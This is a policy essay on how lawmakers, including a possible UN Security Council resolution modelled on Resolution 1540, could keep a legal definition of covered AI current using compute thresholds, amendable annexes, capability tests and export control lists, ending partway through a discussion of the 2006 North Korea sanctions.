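# Keeping a Legal Definition of Covered AI Up to Date: External Lists, Standards and Amendable Annexes

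## Why a definition of covered AI goes out of date

Covered AI means the models, tools, services or developers to which a legal duty applies. Drafters normally define it by something an official can measure or look up, such as the amount of computing used to train a model or an entry on a published list. But AI developers change their methods every few months, so a definition that covered the right systems when it was adopted can miss dangerous ones or include harmless ones two years later.

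An international rule is much harder to amend than a statute, which a parliament can change itself. A UN Security Council resolution needs the votes of nine of the fifteen members and no veto from any of the five permanent members. Some scholars have proposed that the Council do for AI roughly what it did in 2004 for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, when it ordered every state to keep them from terrorists. If the Council did so, it would need a way to update the definition of covered AI without passing a new resolution each time.

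### What the Council ordered in 2004

In 2003, President George W. Bush told the UN General Assembly that the United States would seek a Security Council resolution making it a crime for non-state actors to spread weapons of mass destruction. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Security Council Resolution 1540*, a US draft then circulated among the five permanent members for months before the ten elected members or the public could debate it. The Council unanimously adopted the text as *Resolution 1540* on 28 April 2004.

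It did so under Chapter VII, the part of the UN Charter that deals with threats to the peace. Once the Council determines under Article 39 that such a threat exists, it can take decisions that every UN member must carry out, including those that had no vote. Its options range from trade embargoes to military force. Resolution 1540 is one of the milder measures. Chatham House pointed out in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) that it binds all members but does not authorise force. The Council normally acts on a particular war or government, but this resolution set general rules for all states, which drew objections to the Council acting as a lawmaker.

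States must not support non-state actors that try to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means of delivering them. They must pass and enforce laws that prohibit these actors from making, acquiring, moving or using the weapons, or from helping or paying someone else to. They must also control "related materials" domestically by accounting for them, guarding them, policing the border and controlling exports.

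In a footnote, the Council defined related materials as equipment, materials and technology "covered by relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements" or named on a state's own control list, provided that they could be used for the design, development, production or use of the weapons. A control list is a published list of goods, software and technology that nobody may transfer without a licence, or at all. The Council did not name any treaty, arrangement or list. In paragraph 6 it recognised that national control lists are useful and called upon states to develop them "when necessary". In Council drafting, "decides" creates an obligation and "calls upon" ordinarily does not, so a state must have appropriate controls over related materials but need not adopt any particular list of them.

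This approach copes with change better than it appears to. The Australia Group is an informal group of states that agrees common export controls on chemical and biological items. When its members add a piece of laboratory equipment to their list, the new item argually falls within the words "covered by relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements" without a vote by the Security Council. The footnote doesn't limit the lists to their April 2004 versions, so it is most naturally read as including later ones, though the Council never said so explicitly.

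This makes the definition vague. Two states can comply with it using different lists, and an exporter cannot tell from the resolution whether a given fermenter is covered. For "means of delivery", the Council used a description instead: missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems "specially designed for such use". An official can apply that description without looking anything up, but its scope cannot expand.

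### The same idea for AI

Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, proposed widening resolution 1540 to cover AI's effect on the development and spread of weapons of mass destruction. On her reading, an autonomous AI system already counts as a means of delivery if someone designed it to deliver such a weapon. But dual-use technology, which has both harmless and harmful uses, seems to her to fall outside the resolution, because the resolution's provisions concern things whose specific purpose is proliferation.

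That last claim looks too strong. The footnote on related materials covers technology that "could be used" for the weapons, and export control lists include a lot of ordinary industrial equipment. A general-purpose AI model stays outside the definition only while no relevant treaty, arrangement or national list covers it. So the gap Punzi identified is real, but much of it comes from what the lists leave out.

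Nicolini, in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, suggests either amending resolution 1540 or adopting a separate resolution on emerging technologies. Nicolini is mostly concerned with AI-enabled weapons, such as autonomous drones, as a danger in their own right. A resolution on those weapons would need a far wider definition than one about people using AI to make a pathogen. Punzi's article has no draft clause, and drafting one is the hard part.

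No binding resolution of this kind, or public draft of one, had appeared by the beginning of December 2026, although the Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI systems on 23 September 2026. France argued there that AI makes dual-use expertise more accessible in the cyber, biological and chemical domains, a rationale that would bring the technology within the Council's remit, as Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, asked for agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, answered that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and the United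 States has a veto on the Council.

Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), a report on a ministerial debate on 24 November, notes that an informal expert group on technology had met for the first time on 18 November. Latvia's ambassador, who presided over the Council that month, had already said that it did not intend to set up global AI rules and that this task remained with the General Assembly, according to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*. The Assembly's resolutions do not generally bind states, and the Assembly is also divided. One of its committees approved a draft on the governance of non-military AI by only 79 votes to 57, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

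People who follow the Council closely do not expect this to change soon. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) blames divisions among the permanent members for the shortage of formal Council texts on technology. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* judges that even creating a dedicated subsidiary body for AI would take more consensus than exists. It also finds the question of when AI amounts to a threat to the peace under Article 39 underdeveloped. Talks elsewhere have also been slow. Government experts have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for more than ten years and agreed on core principles, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, but a push by around 100 countries to start negotiating a binding instrument failed in November 2026.

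Anyone drafting for this Council should assume that agreement, if it comes at all, comes once.

### Static references, dynamic references and annexes

Lawyers have long had ways to let part of a text change while the rest stays the same. One group of methods, incorporation by reference, gives legal force to a document written elsewhere by citing it instead of copying it.

A static reference cites one dated version of a document, as in "Covered AI means any model that meets the criteria in List A, in the version of 1 March 2027." If the maintainers of List A improve it in 2028, the legal duty doesn't change until somebody adopts the new version. A dynamic reference cites the document as it changes, as in "Covered AI means any model that meets the criteria in List A, as amended from time to time." The 2028 version then binds automatically, so whoever edits List A is in effect editing the law.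 The Council's footnote on related materials comes close to a dynamic reference but lacks the explicit wording.

An amendable annex keeps the changing part of the definition inside the instrument but gives it an easier amendment procedure, as in "Covered AI means any model described in Annex I, which the Committee may amend."

External lists, standards and amendable annexes each give some power to people other than those who agreed the main text. Whether that drawback is worth accepting depends on how quickly a fixed definition goes out of date. Computing provides an unusually clear example of definitions going out of date.

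### Supercomputers and the MTOPS number

During the 1990s the United States controlled exports of powerful computers using a single measure of performance, millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters calculated it from the processors' specifications, without running any program. In the early 1990s a machine counted as a supercomputer at 195 MTOPS. The Clinton administration soon raised that threshold to 1,500, and from 1996 it sorted countries into tiers with different limits. For one tier of about fifty countries, including China, Russia and India, exporters needed a licence to sell a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a military buyer or above 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian one.

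Congress then made the threshold harder to change. A 1997 defence act required exporters to notify the government of any planned sale of a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to those countries, and it made the president wait 180 days after reporting to Congress before raising that threshold. By 1999 a desktop computer, Apple's Power Mac G4, exceeded it, and Apple mentioned this in its advertising.

The administration announced an increase to 6,500 MTOPS in July 1999. A waiting period delayed the new notification threshold until January 2000, and in February the White House announced the next increase, to 12,500. The threshold rose to 28,000 later that year, 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 in January 2002. For military buyers in the controlled countries, that is a 95-fold rise in six years, or a doubling about every eleven months.

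Raising the limit did not fix a deeper problem, which was that MTOPS measured a single machine. By the late 1990s a buyer could link many cheap machines, each below the limit, to match the performance of a machine above it. The US General Accounting Office, the audit office of Congress, concluded in December 2000 that the system was ineffective, partly for this reason. In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, and it has raised the limit on that measure several times since.

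A technical definition can fail in two ways. Its threshold can be too low, which a committee with power to change the number can easily fix. The quantity it measures can also stop tracking what people were worried about, and a law that lets the committee amend only "the threshold" gives it no way to fix that.

### A line at 10^26 FLOP

The present-day counterpart of MTOPS is training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models above 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California law uses the same threshold, and the European Union uses 10^25 FLOP.

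There are decent reasons to use training compute. Heim and Koessler (2024) argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute correlates with capability, that developers can estimate it before training starts, and that measuring it costs much less than testing a finished model. They recommended it as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, but it causes problems when a drafter makes it the whole definition.

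If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP today can give a non-expert serious help with a biological weapon, how long will it be before a model trained with less compute can do the same?

Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how the compute needed for a fixed level of performance had fallen. They found that it halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to fourteen months. That works out at a gain of about 3 times a year, with a plausible range from 1.8 to 5.3. Other recent estimates run to about 6 times a year. If the yearly gain is *g*, then after *t* years the same performance takes 10^26 divided by *g^t*:

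| Efficiency gain per year | FLOP needed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 5.6 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

Suppose a dangerous capability now takes as much compute as the definition's threshold. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 a year, the capability will take a tenth of the threshold in about two years. At a factor of 6 a year, that will happen in about fifteen months. The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 quickly, about seven months after President Bush's speech calling for it. In seven months, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 1.9 on the lower estimate and 2.8 on the higher.

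These figures are less certain than the table suggests. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and nobody knows whether the compute needed for skill at laboratory protocols falls at the same rate. The earlier work also implied a 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested innovations one by one on small models, added what they could find in the literature, and could account for less than 100-fold. They attributed most of the rest to the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models, whose advantage grows with scale. If they are right, progress for small models has been much slower than the averages imply. But a model trained with 10^25 FLOP is not small by the standard of those experiments, so this finding does little to support keeping a fixed threshold.

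Developers can also make a finished model more capable without better training algorithms. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) reviewed improvements added after the main training, such as teaching a model to use tools. Most of these raised benchmark performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model on a narrower body of data, typically cost under 1% as much as the original training.

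Distillation can transfer a lot of capability to a smaller model with very little compute, by training it on the outputs of a stronger one. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it also fine-tuned an open 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on about 800,000 samples, which it had prepared largely with R1. The resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several mathematics and coding benchmarks. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per word fragment of training data), the Alibaba model had originally taken about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, nearly thirty times below the threshold. OpenAI has not published the training compute of o1-mini, so the comparison does not establish that a model under the threshold matched one over it.

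Reusing a model makes it unclear how to count its training compute. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and another continues the training with 3 × 10^25 more. The finished model took 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP to train, but neither company used that much. Whether it is covered depends on whether the definition adds up the compute of successive developers, and on whether the later developer can find out how much the earlier one used.

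Finally, a user can use more computing when the model answers, by letting it reason for longer or try many solutions and keep the best. A training total doesn't include this computing. Snell and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* that a small model given this extra computing could outperform one 14 times larger for the same total compute, though only on problems where the small model already had some success.

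Multiplying all these factors together would be a mistake, because the yearly efficiency estimates presumably already include some of the gain from distillation. Defenders of a fixed threshold can also fairly reply that efficiency gains help everyone, so the models above 10^26 will still be the most capable. That may be good enough for a law meant to monitor the frontier, but not for a law against weapons misuse, where the absolute level of help matters. A model that can walk someone through making a pathogen is still dangerous after a better model exists.

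A fixed threshold also becomes too broad, because ordinary developers cross it as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. When GPT-4 was released in March 2023, almost no other model was as large, but by mid-2025 Epoch had counted more than 30 models above 10^25. Unremarkable models will eventually pass 10^26 too, just as the Power Mac passed a fixed threshold in 1999. Some of them will do customer service or translation and pose no special danger, yet their developers will owe the same reports and controls as everyone else.

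The Clinton administration responded by raising the threshold, which did little harm for desktop computers. Raising the AI threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP would do more harm, because it would exempt the translation model along with every efficient model in between that can help with a weapon. Lowering the threshold would cover more of the dangerous models, but also many more harmless ones.

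## Choosing which parts of the definition are fixed and which can change

Since no single number will stay right, a drafter has to decide which parts of the definition the Security Council should fix permanently and which someone else may change later. The resolution should state the purpose of the duty and its outer limits, while an amendable annex should contain the measurements, numbers, test methods and names of particular models.

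For AI-assisted weapons misuse, the fixed part might read: "All States shall control AI models, tools and services that could materially help a non-state actor to make, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons." A second sentence would refer to the annex, and a third would limit how it can be updated: "The Committee may change any criterion in the annex, including what it measures, but may not cover AI that gives no such help."

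The fixed part should also set the baseline for "materially help". If officials compare each new model with everything already available, including older AI, then once one dangerous model is free to download, a second model with the same abilities adds nothing and falls outside the definition. If they compare each model with what a person could do without AI, the definition covers both models.

The limit on updating is meant to reassure the people who have to agree to it. In their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) list the usual worries: companies fear sudden changes, legislators fear that an agency will stretch a law about extreme risks to cover ordinary chatbots, and the agency may not know enough to update the definition well. They recommend reviews at predictable intervals and a purpose clause that limits updates to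 the most advanced models or those that substantially raise the risk of a named harm.

A drafter can also fix too much of the definition. The final version of SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency reset the compute threshold from 2027. But it also required that training cost more than $100 million, and only the legislature could have changed that figure. As *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out, computing gets cheaper, so a model could one day easily exceed the compute threshold but cost too little to train to be covered. The agency could not have solved this by changing the compute threshold.

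### Defining weapons by their purpose

Some treaties have a definition that needs no updating. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing or keeping biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this test the general purpose criterion.

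The chemical convention's ban also covers chemicals that are on none of its lists. Chlorine, which water companies use everywhere, is one example. When investigators concluded that Syrian government forces had dropped chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma in 2018, the convention did not need to be amended for that to be a chemical weapons attack. The ban also applies to poisons that have not been invented yet.

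The equivalent for AI would require states to prohibit anyone from building, supplying or using an AI system to make one of these weapons. It would cover systems that nobody has thought of yet, without involving a committee.

Purpose is hard to determine, and harder with AI than with chemicals. An inspector can infer something from the amount of a chemical, because a cancer laboratory might plausibly hold a few milligrams of ricin but not a few kilograms. The language model that a terrorist downloads is identical to the one a chemistry student uses. A ban based on purpose also gives the company that made the model no duty to test it or guard it against theft, because the company's own purpose was peaceful.

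The criterion is also uncertain in court. Congress kept the broad definition when it wrote the chemical convention into US criminal law. Federal prosecutors used it against Carol Anne Bond, who had spread irritant chemicals on the car door and mailbox of her husband's lover. The Supreme Court sided with Bond in 2014. Chief Justice Roberts noted that, on the government's reading, a parent who thought about poisoning goldfish with vinegar would possess a chemical weapon.

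Inspectors therefore need something more concrete. The Chemical Weapons Convention has schedules of particular chemicals, and factories that handle more than set amounts of these chemicals must declare them, though the ban extends far beyond the schedules. The Biological Weapons Convention has no schedules or inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for more than fifteen years after ratifying it.

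An AI resolution could copy the chemical arrangement by banning activities for everybody according to their purpose and using an annex to set out who must test, secure, license or report. The Council did roughly this in resolution 1540, which banned weapons activities outright and used treaties and control lists for related materials. If the annex went out of date, deliberate misuse would still be illegal, and only the precautionary duties would be outdated.

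### What the annex could measure

Drafters have mostly considered five kinds of criteria for the annex, which differ greatly in how long they last and how easy they are to apply.

| Criterion | How fast it ages | Who can verify it | When a developer knows it is covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Within a year or two | Outsiders, roughly, with hardware or training records | Usually before training |
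| Measured capability | Slowly for the ability itself, faster for each test | Anyone with access to the model and a sound test | After training |
| Risk | Slowly | Nobody yet, to an agreed standard | Perhaps only when a regulator decides |
| Developer size | Over several years | Auditors and tax authorities | Usually at the start of the year |
| Named models | At the next release | Anyone, unless someone has altered or renamed the model | When the name goes on the list |

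Training compute is the easiest criterion to verify. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the European Commission's research centre, describes two ways to estimate it. One multiplies the number of chips by their speed, running time and rate of use. The other is the usual rule of thumb based on parameters and training data. For Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B, the second method gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a far more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. When some inputs are guesses, the two methods can differ by a factor of two, which is still close enough to distinguish a model trained with 10^24 FLOP from one trained with 10^26.

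Erben and colleagues also estimate that a developer will normally know that it will cross a threshold one to three weeks before its main training run starts. This estimate is closer to an educated guess than a finding, because they based it on limited public information and general reasoning about how companies plan. But none of the other technical criteria provides any notice before training.

What counts as training is less settled. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether a developer should count the computing used to produce artificial training data, and whether repeated computing should count twice when a run fails and restarts from an earlier point. Erben and colleagues would count all computing that contributes directly to the finished model unless a rule excludes it. New training methods will raise more questions, so the counting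 rules should go in the annex with the number.

A single compute threshold is also too crude to cover models that could help someone make weapons. President Biden's 2023 order set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for most models but 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses. A specialised model trained with a thousandth of the compute can still be useful to a weapon-maker, and a drafter who copied only the better-known 10^26 threshold would leave it out.

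Measured capability is much closer to what the Council would care about. If the criterion is that a model helps a novice complete a dangerous laboratory procedure, better training algorithms don't make it obsolete, since a smaller model that can do the same is also covered. But somebody has to build a test that predicts whether a model would give that help, and *Legal Considerations* describes capabilities as far harder to measure accurately than compute. Publishing a detailed weapons test would also be unwise, so most developers would depend on a few trusted evaluators to tell them whether their models were covered.

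The paper suggests that lawmakers can describe the capability in general terms in the main text and leave the exact tests to a regulator who can replace them. The main text should also settle whether evaluators test a model with its safeguards on or off. Under the Biden order, a model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to block dangerous uses. That is right for a model whose weights (the learned numbers that make it work) are public, because users can often remove the safeguards. It may be too strict for a model that people can reach only through the company's service.

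Risk depends on a model's capabilities and on other factors, such as how well society can defend itself. A model that can help someone spread a known virus poses less risk once everyone has a vaccine. Risk therefore belongs in the fixed purpose, but it is a poor test for which models are covered, because two competent officials could assess the same model and reasonably disagree about its risk.

Naming models makes it certain which ones are covered, but only for a short time. The next release will have another name, and anyone can slightly retrain a public model and rename it. A would-be poisoner could also use a public list to choose which models to try. Names are useful mainly as a supplement to general criteria, so that a regulator can quickly add a model the criteria missed.

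Another possible criterion is how widely people use a model, which the EU takes into account. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another study for the Commission's research centre, proposes a way to measure it. Using reach as a criterion makes sense for harms such as bias, which add up over millions of users, but makes little sense for weapons, where one user may be enough to cause the harm.

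### Two laws that already have an updating procedure

The European Union lets its executive, the European Commission, change the definition. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and its developer owes extra duties, if the model has "high impact capabilities". Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer can rebut this presumption by showing that the model falls short of the most advanced models, as Maldonado notes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a comment for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank.

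The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, its training data, its benchmark results and its number of users. The EU thus combines a vague definition whose scope can change without amendment, a precise number that officials can change, and a way to add individual models.

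To change the number, the Commission adopts a delegated act, a regulation that changes limited parts of a law under powers given to it by the lawmakers. Under *Article 97* of the EU AI Act, the Commission must first consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member governments sit, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. An objection from either one blocks the act. Either can also revoke the Commission's power at any time. The power lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

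No single government can block an update, because an objection requires a majority of all members in the Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council. Unless the objection period is extended, the formal steps after adoption take three months. That is well under the eight months that Ho and colleagues estimated it takes for the compute needed to reach a given performance to halve.

In practice the threshold has not changed. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief governments that September on plans to update it, and that France and Germany wanted it higher to ease the burden on local firms. In November a technology industry group complained that the Commission's package of changes to its digital laws had left the "outdated" threshold alone, according to Euronews (2025). *EU Commission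 sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) described an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change by April. Article 51 still contained 10^25 in September 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act to change it by early December.

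A fast procedure evidently isn't enough to keep the definition up to date. The Commission "shall" amend the threshold "when necessary", but lawmakers set no date for deciding whether a change is necessary. The governments and companies pressing for change also wanted the number raised, and a committee dealing with weapons would face the same lobbying when the evidence supported a lower one.

Erben and colleagues also recommended a threshold of 10^26 on practical grounds, because 10^25 would catch too many older models for officials to examine properly. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 at various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, so a regulator could hardly have planned its staffing around them. Raising the threshold would help only temporarily. Maldonado cites Epoch AI projections of about 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

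California's SB 53 has a weaker update procedure but a firmer timetable. The statute sets a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP and requires the California Department of Technology to recommend each year whether and how to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", the last of which must have annual revenue above $500 million. The first report to the legislature is due by 1 January 2027, and the department took public comments until the end of May 2026.

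The legislators also required the department to consider similar thresholds in international standards and federal law, and the views of academics, industry, open-source developers and government. It must ask whether a developer can tell before training or releasing a model that the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These are good criteria for any annex, but they favour compute thresholds over capability thresholds, since a developer can't measure the capabilities of a model it hasn't trained.

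The department can only recommend changes to the definition. If legislators passed its first proposals in 2027, the new definition would ordinarily take effect in January 2028, about nineteen months after the department stopped taking comments. At the rate estimated by Ho and colleagues, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance would fall by a factor of about 5 in that time.

Other lawmakers have copied California. According to Maldonado, New York removed a cost test and the coverage of distilled models from its own law in March 2026 to match California's wording, and Illinois and the drafters of a federal bill used the same threshold. A shared threshold is convenient for companies but harder to change. Each legislature now has a reason to wait for the others, and California's department must align its recommendations with any federal definition that is consistent with the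 state law's purposes.

The two laws suggest combining the EU's power to decide with California's fixed review date. A body as divided as the Security Council would get little use out of either one alone.

### Thresholds that adjust themselves

A drafter might avoid these delays by writing a formula that adjusts the definition without a new decision. California legislators tried this in the May 2024 version of SB 1047. That version covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and any model trained with enough compute that people could reasonably expect it to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024.

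In principle this fixes the aging problem, because the effective threshold falls without a vote as training becomes more efficient, but somebody still has to estimate how fast it falls. At the lowest and highest estimates of the yearly gain, 1.8 and 6 times, the thresholds after three years would differ 37-fold. A company whose model fell between those thresholds wouldn't know whether the law applied to it, and a regulator who published an official estimate could expect a lawsuit.

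The formula would also have compared every later model with a 2024 model that no company had released. *Legal Considerations* put the most capable models of 2024 at no more than 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and Maldonado identifies xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model to pass 10^26. A better version would name an existing model, require a copy to be kept for testing, and specify the tests. The tests should measure weapons-related skills, because a model can be mediocre in general but very good at designing proteins.

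Erben and colleagues discuss a formula that goes the other way, with the threshold set at a tenth of the largest known training run. They object that developers can't plan around a threshold that depends on their competitors, and that the leading companies could time their announcements to influence it. For example, if the largest known run is 10^27 FLOP, the threshold is 10^26. If a company then announces a run of 5 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 5 × 10^26, and rivals whose largest runs fall between the old and new thresholds are immediately free of the duty.

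Training runs have grown four- or fivefold a year, so over three years this threshold would rise by a factor of 64 to 125. The SB 1047 formula would lower its threshold by a factor of 6 to 216 over the same period. Both approaches keep the definition up to date, but the first tracks the frontier while the second tracks a fixed level of ability, and only the second is suitable for addressing weapons misuse.

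The US AI Diffusion rule of January 2025, which restricted exports of advanced chips and model weights, used a third kind of formula. It controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP but exempted those less powerful than the best model whose weights were already public. This follows ordinary export control reasoning, since restricting a model achieves little when anyone can download a better one. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, just before most of its requirements were due to apply.

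The exemption would be dangerous in a weapons resolution because it would in effect let a company amend the resolution by publishing a model. If the published model could help someone make a pathogen, every weaker closed model would lose its controls, including some that could still give serious help.

*Legal Considerations* mentions an older approach from American chemicals law that adjusts in a more useful way. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps an inventory of chemicals already in commerce, and any substance not on it counts as new and must go through the agency first. Applied to AI, this approach would cover every model within some broad class until an evaluator had tested it and added it to a list of cleared models. If the committee in charge stopped working, new models would stay covered, whereas an ordinary list would leave them out. Harmless models would have to wait, though,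 and with 200 or more candidates the queue could become long enough for governments to ignore it. The approach seems workable only for a narrow class, such as models trained mainly on biological data.

### Covering developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of this by regulating large AI companies, whatever models they make. A company would be covered once its yearly spending on AI research or computing passed some amount. They point to finance and insurance, where American regulators supervise firms because the products change too quickly.

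Their main evidence is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, shortly before the veto of SB 1047. It gained much of its ability from reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) and from reasoning longer before it replied. The smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Under a spending test, both models would have come from a covered company, and nobody would have needed to calculate their training compute.

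They also argue that some of the danger comes from what a company does rather than from any one model. An employee could sabotage the company's safety systems, or a spy could steal a training method. A regulator that looks only at finished models has no reason to examine either. There are also few companies to supervise, between five and ten in the United States by their count.

Three months earlier, Arnold and Bernardo preferred compute thresholds combined with other measures. They reasoned that the special problems of these models come from the models themselves, while the developers vary considerably. They accepted that longer reasoning improves results, but noted that a model with more training compute still tends to do better when both have equal time to reason.

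For weapons misuse, a more direct objection is that the dangerous developer may be small. A university laboratory can train a model to design proteins. A start-up can train a public model further on virology papers, or distil a large model into a small one, as DeepSeek did. These developers spend far less than a frontier company, and a terrorist group spends even less. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't claim otherwise, as they wrote about the most advanced systems and left specialised ones aside.

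Much of this capability still comes from the big companies, so a developer test is a good basis for some duties. Companies guard model weights, screen customers and report thefts all year, and they can organise this work in advance if they know from their accounts that they are covered. Spending thresholds go out of date slowly, but a drafter should count affiliated companies' spending together, as California does for revenue, or a firm will split itself to stay under the limit. Spending is easy to verify when a company publishes audited accounts, but hard when the company is private or state-owned.

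How the drafter joins the criteria matters as much as which ones are in the annex. In California the strictest duties apply only if a developer has both a model above 10^26 FLOP and revenue above $500 million, so a model is no longer covered once either criterion goes out of date. If the criteria were joined with "or", an outdated one would bring in harmless models, which is expensive and annoying, but a committee can correct this by exempting them. The annex should therefore use "or" for the duty to control models that could help with a weapon. The duty would apply if there is a large developer, a model that passes a weapons-related capability test, or a specialised biological model above its own compute threshold.

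## Referring to export control lists kept by groups of states

A drafter who wants experts to update the annex could refer to lists that experts already maintain. Four informal groups of governments publish lists of goods, software and technology that can help someone make weapons, and revise them most years. The UN Security Council has relied on such lists in binding resolutions since 2006, so there is a record of how long a new version takes to become binding on every UN member.

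### How the groups write their lists

India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters of nuclear equipment responded by founding the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). The Australia Group first met in 1985, after Iraq made chemical weapons partly with ingredients from Western companies. Seven industrial countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987. The Wassenaar Arrangement followed in 1996 and took over much of the work of CoCom, the Western embargo committee of the Cold War.

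| Group | What its lists cover | Members | Permanent Council members in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Nuclear material and equipment, and dual-use items | 48 states | All five |
| Australia Group | Chemicals, pathogens, toxins, and laboratory and factory equipment | 42 states and the EU | France, UK, US |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Missiles, drones and their parts | 35 states | France, Russia, UK, US |
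| Wassenaar Arrangement | Conventional arms, and dual-use items including computers and software | 42 states | France, Russia, UK, US |

The groups work in much the same way. A government proposes a new entry or a change to an old one, technical experts debate the wording, and a plenary meeting, normally held once a year, adopts it if every member agrees. An unopposed proposal can pass in about a year. Three of the groups publish their lists on their own websites. The NSG sends its lists to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which publishes them as an information circular, INFCIRC/254. Part 1 covers items made for nuclear use and Part 2 covers dual-use items. Each edition has a revision number, so a citation such as INFCIRC/254/Rev.13/Part 1 identifies the exact version.

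The entries are specific. The Australia Group's entry for DNA synthesisers, for instance, covers only automated machines designed to produce continuous strands longer than 1,500 bases with an error rate below 5% in a single run. A licensing officer can check these criteria against the manufacturer's specifications.

The groups are based on political promises, so members have no legal duty to follow the lists. Each government writes the lists into its own export law and makes its own decisions on licences. An entry normally requires an exporter to ask permission rather than banning the export, so a slightly overbroad entry creates some extra paperwork.

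When the Security Council cites a list in a Chapter VII resolution, controls that 48 governments apply voluntarily become compulsory for all 193 UN member states, and the Council can impose a much harsher duty than a licensing requirement.

### North Korea in 2006

North Korea tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006. Five days later, the UN Security Council adopted resolution 1718, which required every state to stop supplying the country with items that could help its weapons programmes. Nobody could have written a technical list of those items in five days, so the Council cited two documents that reproduced existing lists. S/2006/814 contained the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of nuclear items, and S/2006/815 contained the Missile Technology Control Regime's list of missile items. These were static references. Because the resolution cited the lists by UN document number, it did not have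 to name the groups.

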